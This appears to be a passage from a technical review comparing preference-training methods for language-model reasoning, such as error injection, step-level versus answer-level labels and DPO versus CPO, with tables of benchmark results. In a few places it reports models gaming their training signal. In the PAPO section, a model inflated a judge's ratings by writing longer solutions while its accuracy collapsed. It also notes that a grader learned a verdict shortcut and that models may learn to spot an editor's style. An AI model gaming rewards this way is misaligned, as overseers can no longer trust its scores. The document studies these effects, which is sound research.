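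Lu, Zhu and Yu compared this method with DPO on random pairs labelled by final answer. All the models have 1.5 billion parameters, and the table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Starting model | MATH before | Random pairs | Selected pairs | GSM8K before | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| The same after SFT | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
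| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

The selected pairs did better on both tests from all three starting points, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. Standard deviations across repeated runs were at most 0.7, so this evidence is stronger than that from most of the comparisons in mathematics. Selection and weighting changed together, but the small range of the weights suggests that selection caused most of the improvement.

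These mistakes may not have been the models' own. According to one passage, the model in training wrote the solutions, but other passages attribute them to a 7-billion-parameter model and discuss the resulting mismatch. If the larger model wrote them, the experiment shows the value of selecting convincing mistakes, regardless of which model made them.

### Why the rankings differ

Most of these results favour convincing mistakes over obvious or random ones. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that harder negatives consistently gave a better Mathstral-7B model in repeated rounds of DPO on GSM8K. The main exception is the separation measured by Kim and colleagues.

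The results disagree more about whether to use injected errors or the model's own mistakes. Synthetic negatives clearly beat sampled ones in the experiments of Di and colleagues, but the two performed nearly equally in audio DPO and in the ablations of *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*. PACE worked better with failures from the current model than with random negatives, but the study did not test injected errors.

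The models' earlier training could explain some of the disagreement. Di and colleagues began with models that had already learned from their own right and wrong answers through reinforcement learning, so more sampled failures may have added little. The audio model had only been through SFT, and PACE sampled new failures in every round. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a related effect in reinforcement learning. Training on wrong answers alone worked well when the model was already strong at the task, but training on right answers worked better on unfamiliar logic tasks.

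A cleaner experiment would hold the prefix and the chosen step fixed. Researchers would sample next steps from the current model until it made a mistake, then have an editor write a different mistake at the same point. Training one group of models on the sampled mistakes and another on an equal number of injected ones would isolate the effect of the error's source. A third group could add injected errors on problems where the model never failed, to measure the benefit of wider coverage.

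### Learning the editor's style

If one model writes all the chosen traces and another writes all the rejected ones, DPO can reduce its loss by learning to tell the two writers apart. This could have happened in the experiments of Di and colleagues. Their Llama model learned to prefer its own correct solutions to wrong ones from a Qwen-based generator, so any difference between the two models' phrasing predicted the label perfectly. Even their Qwen target models had been trained differently from the generator. In PACE, many chosen traces come from a correction prompt, which could also make them recognisable. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* leaves less room for such cues because the model edits its own steps and the filter allows few changes.

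*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests a related problem in general preference data. It compares pairs from two fixed models, one always chosen and the other always rejected, with pairs from a varied pool of models ranked by a judge. Both sets had the same prompts and the same difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which DPO's implicit reward favours the chosen response, differed by about 27% between the two sets. It should have been similar if the trained models had learned only about quality, so the difference suggests that those trained on the fixed pairs learned to use features of the two models that wrote the responses.

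A simple classifier can give an early warning of unsuitable preference pairs. *More is Less* (2025) trained a linear classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses in safety data. When the responses were very easy to separate, the models trained on them appeared to have learned surface patterns. Pairs that were very hard to separate were also a bad sign, since they might contain too little information about safety. For reasoning traces, the classifier's input should again be only the wording.

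A sham edit would test the objection more directly. The editor rewords a correct step without changing its meaning, and the reworded version becomes the rejected step. For the pencil problem, the editor might change "96 − 15 = 81 pencils remain" to "That leaves 96 − 15 = 81 pencils". If training on such pairs raised accuracy as much as training on real errors, the gain could not come from learning to avoid the errors. Passing both the correct and the faulty step through the same editor would remove much of the cue from the main experiment.

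After training, researchers could also measure how often the model's implicit reward prefers the correct step when the errors come from the original editor, a different editor and the model itself. If the rates were 95%, 60% and 55%, the model would have learned mostly to recognise the original editor's errors, even if its reward accuracy during training was high.

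## Process labels compared with outcome labels

An injected error comes with a process label, because whoever made the edit knows which step is false. Most preference training on reasoning instead uses outcome labels, which take less work to produce. Process labels are worth the extra work only if they distinguish traces that can't be told apart by their final answers, and if models trained on those distinctions reason better.

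### What each label can separate

The table compares three ways of judging pairs of solutions to the pencil problem. Researchers estimate the chance of success from a given step by having a model finish the problem from there many times and counting the right answers.

| Pair | Final answer | Estimated chance of success | Validity of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace and carried error | Different | Different from step 2 | Different from step 2 |
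| Correct trace and hidden error | Same | Different only if the model seldom recovers from the false step | Different from step 2 |
| Two failures, one wrong at step 2 and one at step 3 | Same | Different at step 2 | Different at step 2 |
| Two sound solutions, one much longer | Same | About the same | Same |

Outcome labels are also more reliable than the table suggests. A mistake that a grader overlooks usually still changes the final number, whereas a process label is only as accurate as the check that produced it. The last row matters for DPO because every pair needs a preferred solution. A method that ranks one sound solution above another must be rewarding something other than validity, often brevity.

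### Step labels from people

Uesato and colleagues made the earliest direct comparison, in 2022. They trained models on GSM8K with feedback on either final answers or steps, and had people check the reasoning. Both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, and answer feedback needed fewer labels. But to make faulty reasoning rare among the right answers, they needed either step labels or a learned reward model whose scores resembled step labels. Overall, they reduced the rate of wrong answers from 16.8%, the previous best, to 12.7%, and the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

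On the harder MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues also found a difference in accuracy. People labelled about 800,000 steps of model-written solutions, and a scorer trained on these labels chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority vote.

The two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. A large step scorer replaced the human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results, even when compared with training on whole-solution labels from the same large scorer. Those whole-solution labels could already reject a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, so the remaining advantage seems to come from step labels showing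 where the error is.

Like the results from Chi and Wang's scorer, these are only indirect evidence about DPO, because the scorers chose among finished solutions and did not change the model that generated them.

### Step labels from repeated completions

People cannot label steps for every new model, so Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, replaces their labels with an estimate. As *Full-Step-DPO* explains, a model finishes the problem *N* times from the end of each step. The label of step *i* is

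$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

where *a*<sub>j</sub> is the answer of completion *j* and *a*\* is the right answer. A more lenient yes-or-no version calls the step correct if any completion succeeds.

Both versions depend on how well the model continues from a step, as well as on whether the step is valid. If *N* is 8 and the model recovers from "96 − 15 = 72" in 10% of attempts, there is a 57% chance that at least one completion succeeds and the yes-or-no version labels the false step correct. On a hard problem, a valid step might lead to the right answer in only 5% of attempts. There is then a 66% chance that all eight completions fail and the valid step is labelled wrong.

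The resulting scorers do worse on hard problems, as expected from these errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compares two 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorers on *ProcessBench*, one trained on human step labels and the other on Math-Shepherd's estimates. They score 68.2 and 62.5 respectively on GSM8K, but 44.3 and 7.7 on Omni-MATH. The two scorers learned from different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with SCAN, a newer method that cleans up the estimates, averaged 61.7. Without this training, the same model scored 63.8 when asked to judge the steps.

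The label of an injected error does not depend on any model's skill. It is right as long as the original trace is correct and the edit makes the step false. It also needs no extra completions, whereas estimating labels for 32 five-step solutions to a problem, with eight completions per step, takes 1,280 completions. But estimation works for any step a model writes, including mistakes that nobody thought to inject.

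### Preference pairs of whole solutions

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang et al., 2024) shows that training with answer labels alone can substantially improve accuracy. A model writes several solutions to each question. Solutions with right answers become chosen traces and the rest become rejected ones, while a likelihood term in the loss keeps the chosen traces probable. The updated model then writes the solutions for the next round. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat from 55.6% to 81.6%.

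This method has no step labels. It makes a false step less probable only because the step belongs to a solution with a wrong answer, and it makes the sound steps in that solution less probable too. A survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the method as penalising incorrect intermediate steps, but the method does not single those steps out.

Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, keep such answer-labelled pairs and add pairs in which both solutions reach the right answer. They have the model retry problems from intermediate steps, then train a process reward model to predict how many retries succeed. They rank the solutions that reach the right answer by the product of the reward model's step scores. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. LogiQA-v2 and ReClor are sets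 of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Model | Test | Before DPO | Answer-labelled pairs | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, trained on LogiQA-v2 | LogiQA-v2 | 45.5 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| | ReClor | 53.4 | 60.4 | 61.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on ReClor | LogiQA-v2 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 47.4 |
| | ReClor | 48.8 | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-2B | GSM8K | 45.8 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| | MATH | 14.1 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
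| DeepSeekMath-7B | GSM8K | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| | MATH | 45.1 | 46.3 | 46.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the answer-labelled pairs. The added pairs contributed 0.5 to 2.4 points in five comparisons and made almost no difference in the other three.

The added pairs may have had a larger effect on the reasoning. GPT-4 compared the two trained models' solutions to 261 logic questions that both had answered correctly, and rated the solutions from the model trained with the added pairs better overall in 67.8% of cases, more reasonable in 52.5% and more concise in nearly 60%. Some of this preference may be for brevity, because multiplying step scores together favours shorter solutions. At 0.95 per step, a five-step solution scores 0.77 and a 15-step one 0.46, even if every step is sound.

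### Replacing the first false step

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model's failed solutions. GPT-4 or a person reads each one and records the first false step. The model then continues from the correct steps before it, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen step. GPT-4 or a person can also remove chosen steps that are wrong even though the continuation reached the right answer. The procedure produced about 10,000 pairs.

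In one published example, the task is to find the smallest positive *x* for which *x* + 4609 and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The model correctly reduces this to finding the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12, but then writes "−2505 + 12 · 210 = 30", although the sum is 15. The chosen step instead divides −2505 by 12 to get the remainder, 3.

Like a pair with an injected error, the result has a shared prefix, a correct next step and an incorrect one. The model made this mistake itself, but GPT-4 has to locate it, whereas the position of an injected error is already known. Which model generated the correct step also seemed to matter. Qwen2-7B reached 55.8% on MATH when it generated the chosen steps itself and 55.1% when GPT-4 generated them.

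Lai and colleagues compared Step-DPO with ordinary DPO using 5,000 training examples. On MATH, ordinary DPO raised Qwen2-7B from 54.8% to 55.0% and Qwen2-72B from 61.7% to 62.5%. Step-DPO raised the same models to 55.8% and 64.1%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so even the 1.6-point gap on the larger model suggests but doesn't establish that Step-DPO is better.

*Full-Step-DPO* tested the same approach on four models. The next table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added or removed.

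| Starting model | DPO: MATH, GSM8K | Step-DPO: MATH, GSM8K | Full-Step-DPO: MATH, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | −3.4, −7.0 | +0.7, +1.9 | +2.3, +3.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | −9.2, −16.2 | −0.8, +1.6 | +2.4, +3.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.0, +0.9 | +1.2, +0.2 | +1.5, +1.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | −33.9, −61.0 | +1.0, +0.1 | +1.5, +1.0 |

Qwen2-7B probably collapsed under DPO because that training run failed, since Lai and colleagues started from the same model and their DPO run improved it slightly. Full-Step-DPO's steady lead over Step-DPO is more informative, but it does not show that process labels are better than outcome labels.

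Full-Step-DPO scores steps with a process reward model trained on final-answer labels copied to every step. The correct step "12 × 8 = 96" is therefore labelled wrong in the carried-error pencil trace, because the final answer is wrong, while the incorrect step "96 − 15 = 72" is labelled right in the hidden-error trace. With 32 solutions per problem, the scorer can learn that the first line usually leads to success, but the labels provide no independent evidence that any step is valid. The method also forms 16 pairs per problem, so its advantage may come from more pairs or from better use of outcome labels.

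### Step preferences on long traces

*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* presents the newest version of Step-DPO, and the same question about labels applies to it. One part of the model, the planner, writes a short description of each step, such as its subgoal, and another part, the executor, writes the step itself. After SFT on about 80,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, both parts learn from step-level pairs.

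Here too, the labels come only from final answers. The method takes two candidate steps with the same prefix and estimates each step's chance of success from eight completions. It keeps the pair only if the logarithms of the two chances differ by more than 0.4, which means the better step's chance must be at least about 1.5 times the other's.

The comparison includes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem, rewards correct answers, and makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics tests, a science test and a logic test. Every method used the same amount of training data.

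| Training after SFT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole solutions | 42.0 | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| Step-DPO | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 48.4 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| Multi-level Step-DPO | 54.2 | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Training on step comparisons scored 5.8 to 7.5 points higher than training on whole-solution comparisons. These solutions can run to thousands of tokens, which may explain why the size of the compared unit matters more here than in GSM8K's short solutions. Step-DPO and outcome-reward GRPO performed about equally well. The multi-level method did best, but it also adds a planner. The two-level Llama model averaged 55.3 with ordinary DPO in place of Step-DPO, so both the planner and the step-level comparison contributed.

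None of these numbers separately measures how much it helps to know that a step is valid. Of the step-level methods above, only the original Step-DPO has someone judge validity, and even it uses the final answer to select candidates for the chosen step. Other projects also base the label on the outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which changes individual steps to find the one that causes a failure, then pairs that step with a correction.

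### Two right answers, one better argument

In *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), both solutions in each DPO pair reach the right answer through the same intermediate results. They differ only in how well the text justifies those results, so both would get the same outcome label.

The researchers study models that can run Python code while solving a problem. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two members plus the product of two others equals the product of the remaining two. It used a script to search for such sets, found those starting at 1, 2 and 6, and gave these as the only ones. The answer is right, but the solution doesn't prove that there are no larger sets, which a finite search cannot rule out.

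One study used 1,679 competition problems for which code is useful but not sufficient, with 1,000 kept for testing. Across seven models, access to Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, but it also raised the share of reference-solution steps that the models left out from 46.2% to 48.8%. Algebraic and arithmetic errors became less common, while gaps in logic and unsupported assumptions became more common.

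For the chosen traces in their training pairs, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to derive solutions mathematically and treat code results only as hints. For the rejected traces, they selected the two longest passages that followed a block of code and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one to rely on the computed results and skip some of the reasoning. They left the code and its output unchanged, and kept a rewrite only if it preserved the intermediate and final results.

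This is error injection with a single error type, a missing justification. The pairs resemble the faulty logic chain that still reached the right conclusion in Chi and Wang's data, but here they were used to train a solver. The next table gives the results for GPT-4.1. A GPT-5 judge counted the missing reference steps and chose the better of two solutions, and a process reward model rated the steps. These three measures cover only problems where the final answer was right.

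| GPT-4.1 | Right answers | Missing reference steps | Preferred to the original Python version | Step rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6 |
| With Python | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9 |
| With Python and the instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9 |
| With Python, after DPO | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3 |

DPO changed the reasoning more than the accuracy. After DPO, the model answered six more problems correctly out of 1,000, a difference chance could easily explain. It left out fewer of the reference steps, and the judge preferred its solutions in 58.2% of comparisons. If there were about 200 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 65%, so the preference is probably real but could be slight.

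The step rating, however, fell from 85.9 before DPO to 83.3 after it. The article describes this as a failure to fully restore the quality of the version without Python, but the rating did not recover at all. Writing out more of the derivation gives a model more chances to make a mistake, which could explain the fall. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that process reward models also rate long solutions unreliably. The training seems to have made solutions more complete without making their individual steps more accurate.

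The rejected traces may also have been easy to recognise. The rewriting prompt suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model could have learned to avoid those phrases. A judge looking for unjustified leaps might then prefer its solutions partly for their wording. The missing-step measure is less affected by wording because it checks for particular deductions, but it penalises valid solutions that use different steps from the reference.

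Fatahi Bayat and colleagues show that process pairs can change a model's reasoning even when outcome labels would give no signal. They did not train a second model on answer-labelled pairs, so their experiment does not measure how much ordinary DPO would have changed the same model. SFT on the chosen solutions would be another useful control, to show whether the rejected traces contributed anything.

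### The case for rewarding answers alone

Outcome labels have done best in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new solutions and learns from its current mistakes. DPO on a fixed set of pairs never goes beyond the responses in the dataset, and Wang and colleagues list this lack of exploration among its main limitations. Checking final answers also doesn't reward a model for imitating an editor's style.

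Rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to check steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the trained model is a grader that reads a finished solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step, and decides whether the whole solution is correct. GRPO rewards only this final verdict. A grader that looks for the faulty step will usually give a better verdict, so the reward should reinforce careful checking.

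With 3,200 labelled solutions, this method, called TIPS, raised the *ProcessBench* score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen thinking model from 60.3 to 85.2. That is higher than GPT-5.4-Instruct without extra training (79.4) but lower than o1-mini. With the related Qwen instruct model, TIPS reached 77.7, while two other ways of learning step scores from outcome labels reached 45.3 and 41.5 with about 60 times as much data.

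An inequality gives part of the explanation:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

*R* is the model's internal state before it starts to write, *Z* is its written reasoning, *Y* is the true step labels and *D* is the true verdict. The left side is the information the reasoning adds about the step labels. On the right, *H*(*D* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the verdict before the reasoning, *H*<sub>b</sub>(*P*<sub>e</sub>) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the grader's error rate, and *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*) is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the step labels are known.

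Suppose the two verdicts are equally likely beforehand, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the grader errs 5% of the time, at most about 0.29 bits of that uncertainty remain after its reasoning. If the step labels leave 0.1 bits undecided, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 ≈ 0.61 bits of information about the step labels. This bound can never exceed one bit, because the verdict has only two possible values, whereas identifying one faulty step among eight takes three bits. The theorem therefore explains why a good grader must learn whether a solution contains an error, but not why it learns where the error is. The evidence that it learns the location is the *ProcessBench* score.

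The effect also has limits. Training raised the model's ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points when it gave labels without first writing out its reasoning, compared with 13.9 points when it wrote the reasoning first. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdicts kept improving while step-level accuracy rose and then fell, apparently because the model learned a shortcut to the verdict. On AgentProcessBench, which tests step labels for models that use tools, the gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

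TIPS also shares a limitation of outcome labels, which miss errors in solutions with correct final answers. If the grader rejects the hidden-error trace because of its false subtraction, it loses its reward, because the final answer is right. It earns the reward by accepting the solution, whether it excuses the false step or identifies the error and disregards it in the verdict. And since TIPS trains a grader, its success does not show that outcome rewards make a solver's own steps valid.

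### When the answer reward runs out

For solvers, outcome rewards become less informative as training succeeds. GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average of its group, so a group with only right answers provides no signal. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of solutions in groups without a signal rose from about 40% to 69% as they trained Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3%, then fell to 43.0% by the end of training.

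Replacing the outcome reward with a process reward gave far worse results. Tan and colleagues had a 20-billion-parameter judge read each solution and rate its reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 training steps, but the model then learned to get higher ratings by writing longer solutions. Solution length grew rapidly, and accuracy later fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 training steps while the average rating approached its maximum.

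PAPO uses both rewards but applies the process reward only to solutions with right answers. It computes two advantages and adds them:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i^{\text{out}} - \mu^{\text{out}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}} + \frac{r_i^{\text{proc}} - \mu_C^{\text{proc}}}{\sigma_C^{\text{proc}}}.$$

Here *r* is a solution's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. The subscript *C* limits the average to solutions with right answers, and the second term is zero for every other solution. If all eight solutions in a group are right, and the judge gives four of them a 1 and four a 0.5, the outcome term is zero for all eight. The process term is +1 for the better four and −1 for the others, so the group still provides a training signal.

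PAPO raised the peak score on OlympiadBench from 46.3% to 51.3%. Across five models and six tests, it beat reinforcement learning without the process term in 28 of 30 comparisons. Multiplying the two rewards before normalising them, which also gives wrong answers no reward, reached 46.7%. The judge is given the reference solution, so its ratings add information that the answer check lacks. It rates whole solutions rather than individual steps, so the result supports using it to rank solutions that reach the right answer, but does not show that it can locate the first error.

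In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found a large benefit from a process reward alone, but in a much easier setting. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps whose values matched the calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long solutions. A program could compute this reward exactly, so training did not depend on a judge whose mistakes the model could exploit. They tested accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and the validity of whole traces on 45.

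| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – |

The process reward's accuracy was nearly ten points higher than the outcome reward's, a difference too large to be explained by chance in the selection of test questions. According to the abstract, the process reward also led to more valid steps and to solutions closer to the reference length, but the article's results contradict this. About 10 of its 45 traces (22%) were valid, compared with 18 for the outcome reward. The process reward's traces also deviated most from the reference length and had the lowest share of matching steps.

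The sample is small, but the result is plausible. A model can get partial credit for writing the expected numbers even if the text doesn't connect them. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have fixed this, with 27 of 45 traces valid. Step labels can therefore fail to measure validity if they only compare values.

### Where process pairs fit

Published methods for training open-weight reasoning models rely mainly on outcome rewards. DeepSeek-R1 learned to write long reasoning through GRPO with a rule-based check of the final result, according to *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*. Most later methods kept sparse outcome rewards, often with extra conditions on format and length. Process reward models have been less popular, according to the same article, because steps are hard to define, their correctness is hard to verify, and the model being trained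 can learn to exploit the reward model.

Process pairs avoid the last problem in its usual form, because DPO has no live scorer for the model to exploit. Training on them is also faster. In a second round of training on logic questions, Jiao and colleagues reached 57.3% both with DPO on their combined pairs and with GRPO on combined rewards. DPO took under 16 hours on four GPUs, while GRPO took more than 40. Ordinary answer-labelled pairs reached 56.7% in the same round, so the process pairs added little.

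Process pairs can be used after reinforcement learning, when most answers are already right. Lai and colleagues applied Step-DPO to DeepSeekMath-RL, a model already trained this way, and its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 53.2% on MATH and from 88.2% to 88.7% on GSM8K. The gains were small, and the pairs still came from problems the model had failed. *PAPO* suggests a more promising use, ranking solutions to problems that the model already solves.

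Error injection suits this purpose because it can turn any sound solution into a flawed one with the same answer. In the pencil problem, an editor could change "96 − 15 = 81" to "96 − 15 = 72" and leave "81 / 9 = 9" unchanged. DPO works less well when both traces end with the same line, so the loss should compare only the edited step.

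## Trials outside mathematics: tables, retrieval, maps and computer use

Anyone can check an arithmetic step such as "96 − 15" by recomputing it, but a search query or a mouse click has no such test, so researchers in other fields must first decide what makes a step correct. The trials below build their pairs in the new field, as *Long Listening Thoughts* did for audio, whereas RISE improved programming scores without any programming pairs.

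| Task | A step | An error | The check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map questions | One operation in a plan | Planning a route before finding the places | A program can test the form of the plan |
| Legal citation | A reference to a statute | Citing an article that does not exist | A program looks up the reference |
| Computer use | Some reasoning and a mouse or keyboard action | Clicking the wrong menu | A program tests the final state of the computer |
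| Questions about tables | A lookup, filter or sum | Leaving out a filter | A language model compares the final answer with the reference |
| Questions that need a search | A search query or an answer | Looking up the wrong person | A language model grades each step |
| Medical diagnosis | A stage of clinical reasoning | Reversing cause and effect | A model compares the reasoning with a case report, and a doctor reads a sample |

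### Plans with formal rules

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-Agent*, train a model to answer questions such as "What is the driving time from my hotel to the nearest coffee shop?" The model first writes a plan as a graph. The nodes are items such as the hotel, the coffee shop, the road network and the driving time, and each arrow leads from one item to another that depends on it. A valid plan meets five constraints:

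- **No cycles:** the operations can run in some order.
- **Order of roles:** conditions that narrow the search come first, then supports such as a road network, then the final measurement.
- **Matching types:** each operation accepts the kind of data that the previous one returns.
- **Available data:** the tools can carry out every operation.
- **Connection:** every node lies on a path from the place or time in the question to the final measurement.

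In each DPO pair, the chosen plan meets all five constraints and the rejected plan breaks at least one. The constraints therefore define five error types, and a program could label most violations with very little computation. However, Bao and colleagues do not explain how they produced the invalid plans or how many pairs they used. They may have deliberately damaged valid plans or kept the model's own failures, so the trial is not clear evidence for error injection.

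A plan can also meet all five constraints and still answer the wrong question, for instance by measuring walking time instead of driving time. The pencil trace has a similar problem, since its arithmetic is correct but it skips a step.

On the map test MapEval-API, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 49.6% before training, 56.8% after SFT, 55.1% after DPO alone and 60.6% after both. These percentages are consistent with a test of 280 questions, in which case adding DPO to SFT gave ten more correct answers. SFT trained the model to extract concepts and their roles from a question, while DPO trained it to write whole plans. No model was trained on valid plans alone, so the contribution of the rejected plans is unknown.

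Bao and colleagues also examined 68 wrong answers from their system and traced none to how the graph was built. Most came from poor map data or mismatched search results. If malformed plans are that rare, DPO on them has little left to fix. A program that tests each plan before running it could also catch the remaining ones without training.

### Looking up a legal citation

Looking up a reference takes little more effort than applying a formal rule, but the result depends on how complete the database is. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) compared statute references in 400 model-written answers with those found in Ukrainian court decisions. With an early database of about 22,000 statute provisions, 15% to 21% of the references appeared to be invented. With a later version of about 317,000 provisions, the rate for the same answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%. All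 54 references that the early database had flagged were real.

Ovcharov also built DPO pairs by corrupting verified citations in three ways. After training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model distinguished genuine citations from corrupted ones 99.7% of the time. Ovcharov warns that a model can do this largely from the citations' surface form, much as a leading zero can reveal a scrambled number. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence of legal reasoning. Looking up a real provision also cannot establish that it applies to the case.

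Other legal projects use language models to find faults in the argument itself. In *VERDICT* (2026), the model's own wrong prediction is the rejected response, and a corrected version becomes the chosen one if it is consistent with the statutes. *LegalDrill* (2026) is closer to error injection, because one model sorts a student model's mistakes into types and writes general instructions for reproducing them, then a teacher model writes pairs in which one response contains such a mistake and the other corrects it. The injected errors could then be both of a known type and typical of the student, although both depend on the first model's diagnosis.

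### Finding the wrong turn in a computer task

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to operate a computer from screenshots. Each task has a program that checks the computer's final state and returns a pass or a fail. This makes outcome labels easy to produce, but a failed run can contain dozens of actions, most of them harmless.

To find the mistake, the researchers compare the failed run with a successful run of the same or an equivalent task. They look for the first step at which the two actions differ although the computer is in effectively the same state. They then make two kinds of pair:

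- **Correction:** at that step, the rejected response is the action from the failed run, with its reasoning. The chosen response is adapted from the successful run or written by another model.
- **Reflection:** one step later, the rejected response carries on as if nothing had happened. The chosen response notices the unexpected screen and plans a remedy.

Both responses in a pair have the same history, as in Step-DPO. But the first difference between two runs isn't necessarily an error. One run might open a menu while the other uses a keyboard shortcut, and the shortcut run might fail ten steps later for another reason. DPO would then discourage a sound action. One could test the label by restoring the computer to its state after the suspect action and trying to finish the task several times, but this requires many more runs.

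On OSWorld, a set of about 360 open-ended computer tasks, DPO raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model by 3.2 percentage points and that of a 72-billion-parameter model by 3.0, a gain of about 11 or 12 tasks each. Xue and colleagues point out that success rates vary between runs even when the model always picks its most probable output, because of delays and small differences on the screen.

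The baseline in each case was the same model after SFT on successful runs, so the DPO model had also received more training. In a separate experiment, three rounds of SFT on successful runs raised the larger model's score by 8.1 points, compared with 8.9 for the main sequence of initial training, SFT and DPO. The three-round experiment used up to a million samples, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but it remains unclear how much the rejected actions contributed. The ablations also do not separate the effects of correction and reflection.

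### Tables and the case for a different loss

Questions about several tables require a model to find the right rows, match them across tables and combine the values. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, Singh, Su and Howard (2026) had GPT-4o write a reasoning trace for each question in MMQA, a two-table dataset. They kept the trace if Gemini 2.0 Flash judged that its final answer matched the reference. Gemini then rewrote each correct trace into a plausible wrong one, with instructions to introduce errors at every step. This produced 1,920 pairs.

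In one example, the question asks for the total price of products at catalogue level 8 that have a certain attribute. Two products have the attribute, but only one is at level 8, so the answer is 687.59. The rejected trace omits the level filter and adds both prices, giving 1,303.81. Because the prices and the addition are correct, a program that only looked up each value would miss the error. Comparing the trace's filters with those in a correct database query could reveal it.

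Singh and colleagues compared four kinds of training. The first was SFT on questions and answers, and the second was SFT on the correct traces. The other two started from the second model and used the pairs, with either DPO or contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). The CPO loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

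CPO removes the reference model from the DPO loss and adds a likelihood term for the chosen trace. The table shows average accuracy (%) on four sets of questions about tables.

| Training | Qwen3-14B | Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 25.0 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| SFT on correct traces | 30.5 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| DPO | 16.8 | 26.3 | 21.8 |
| CPO | 41.3 | 34.3 | 33.0 |

Singh and colleagues give three reasons for preferring CPO to DPO. The first, that CPO needs only one model in memory, is correct. The second is that DPO treats all pairs alike, however much worse the rejected trace is, but the CPO loss contains no measure of that difference either. The third is that CPO's likelihood term keeps the model close to the correct traces. This fits the results, since two of the three models did worse with DPO than with SFT on the same traces, as one would expect if DPO lowered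 the probability of the chosen traces.

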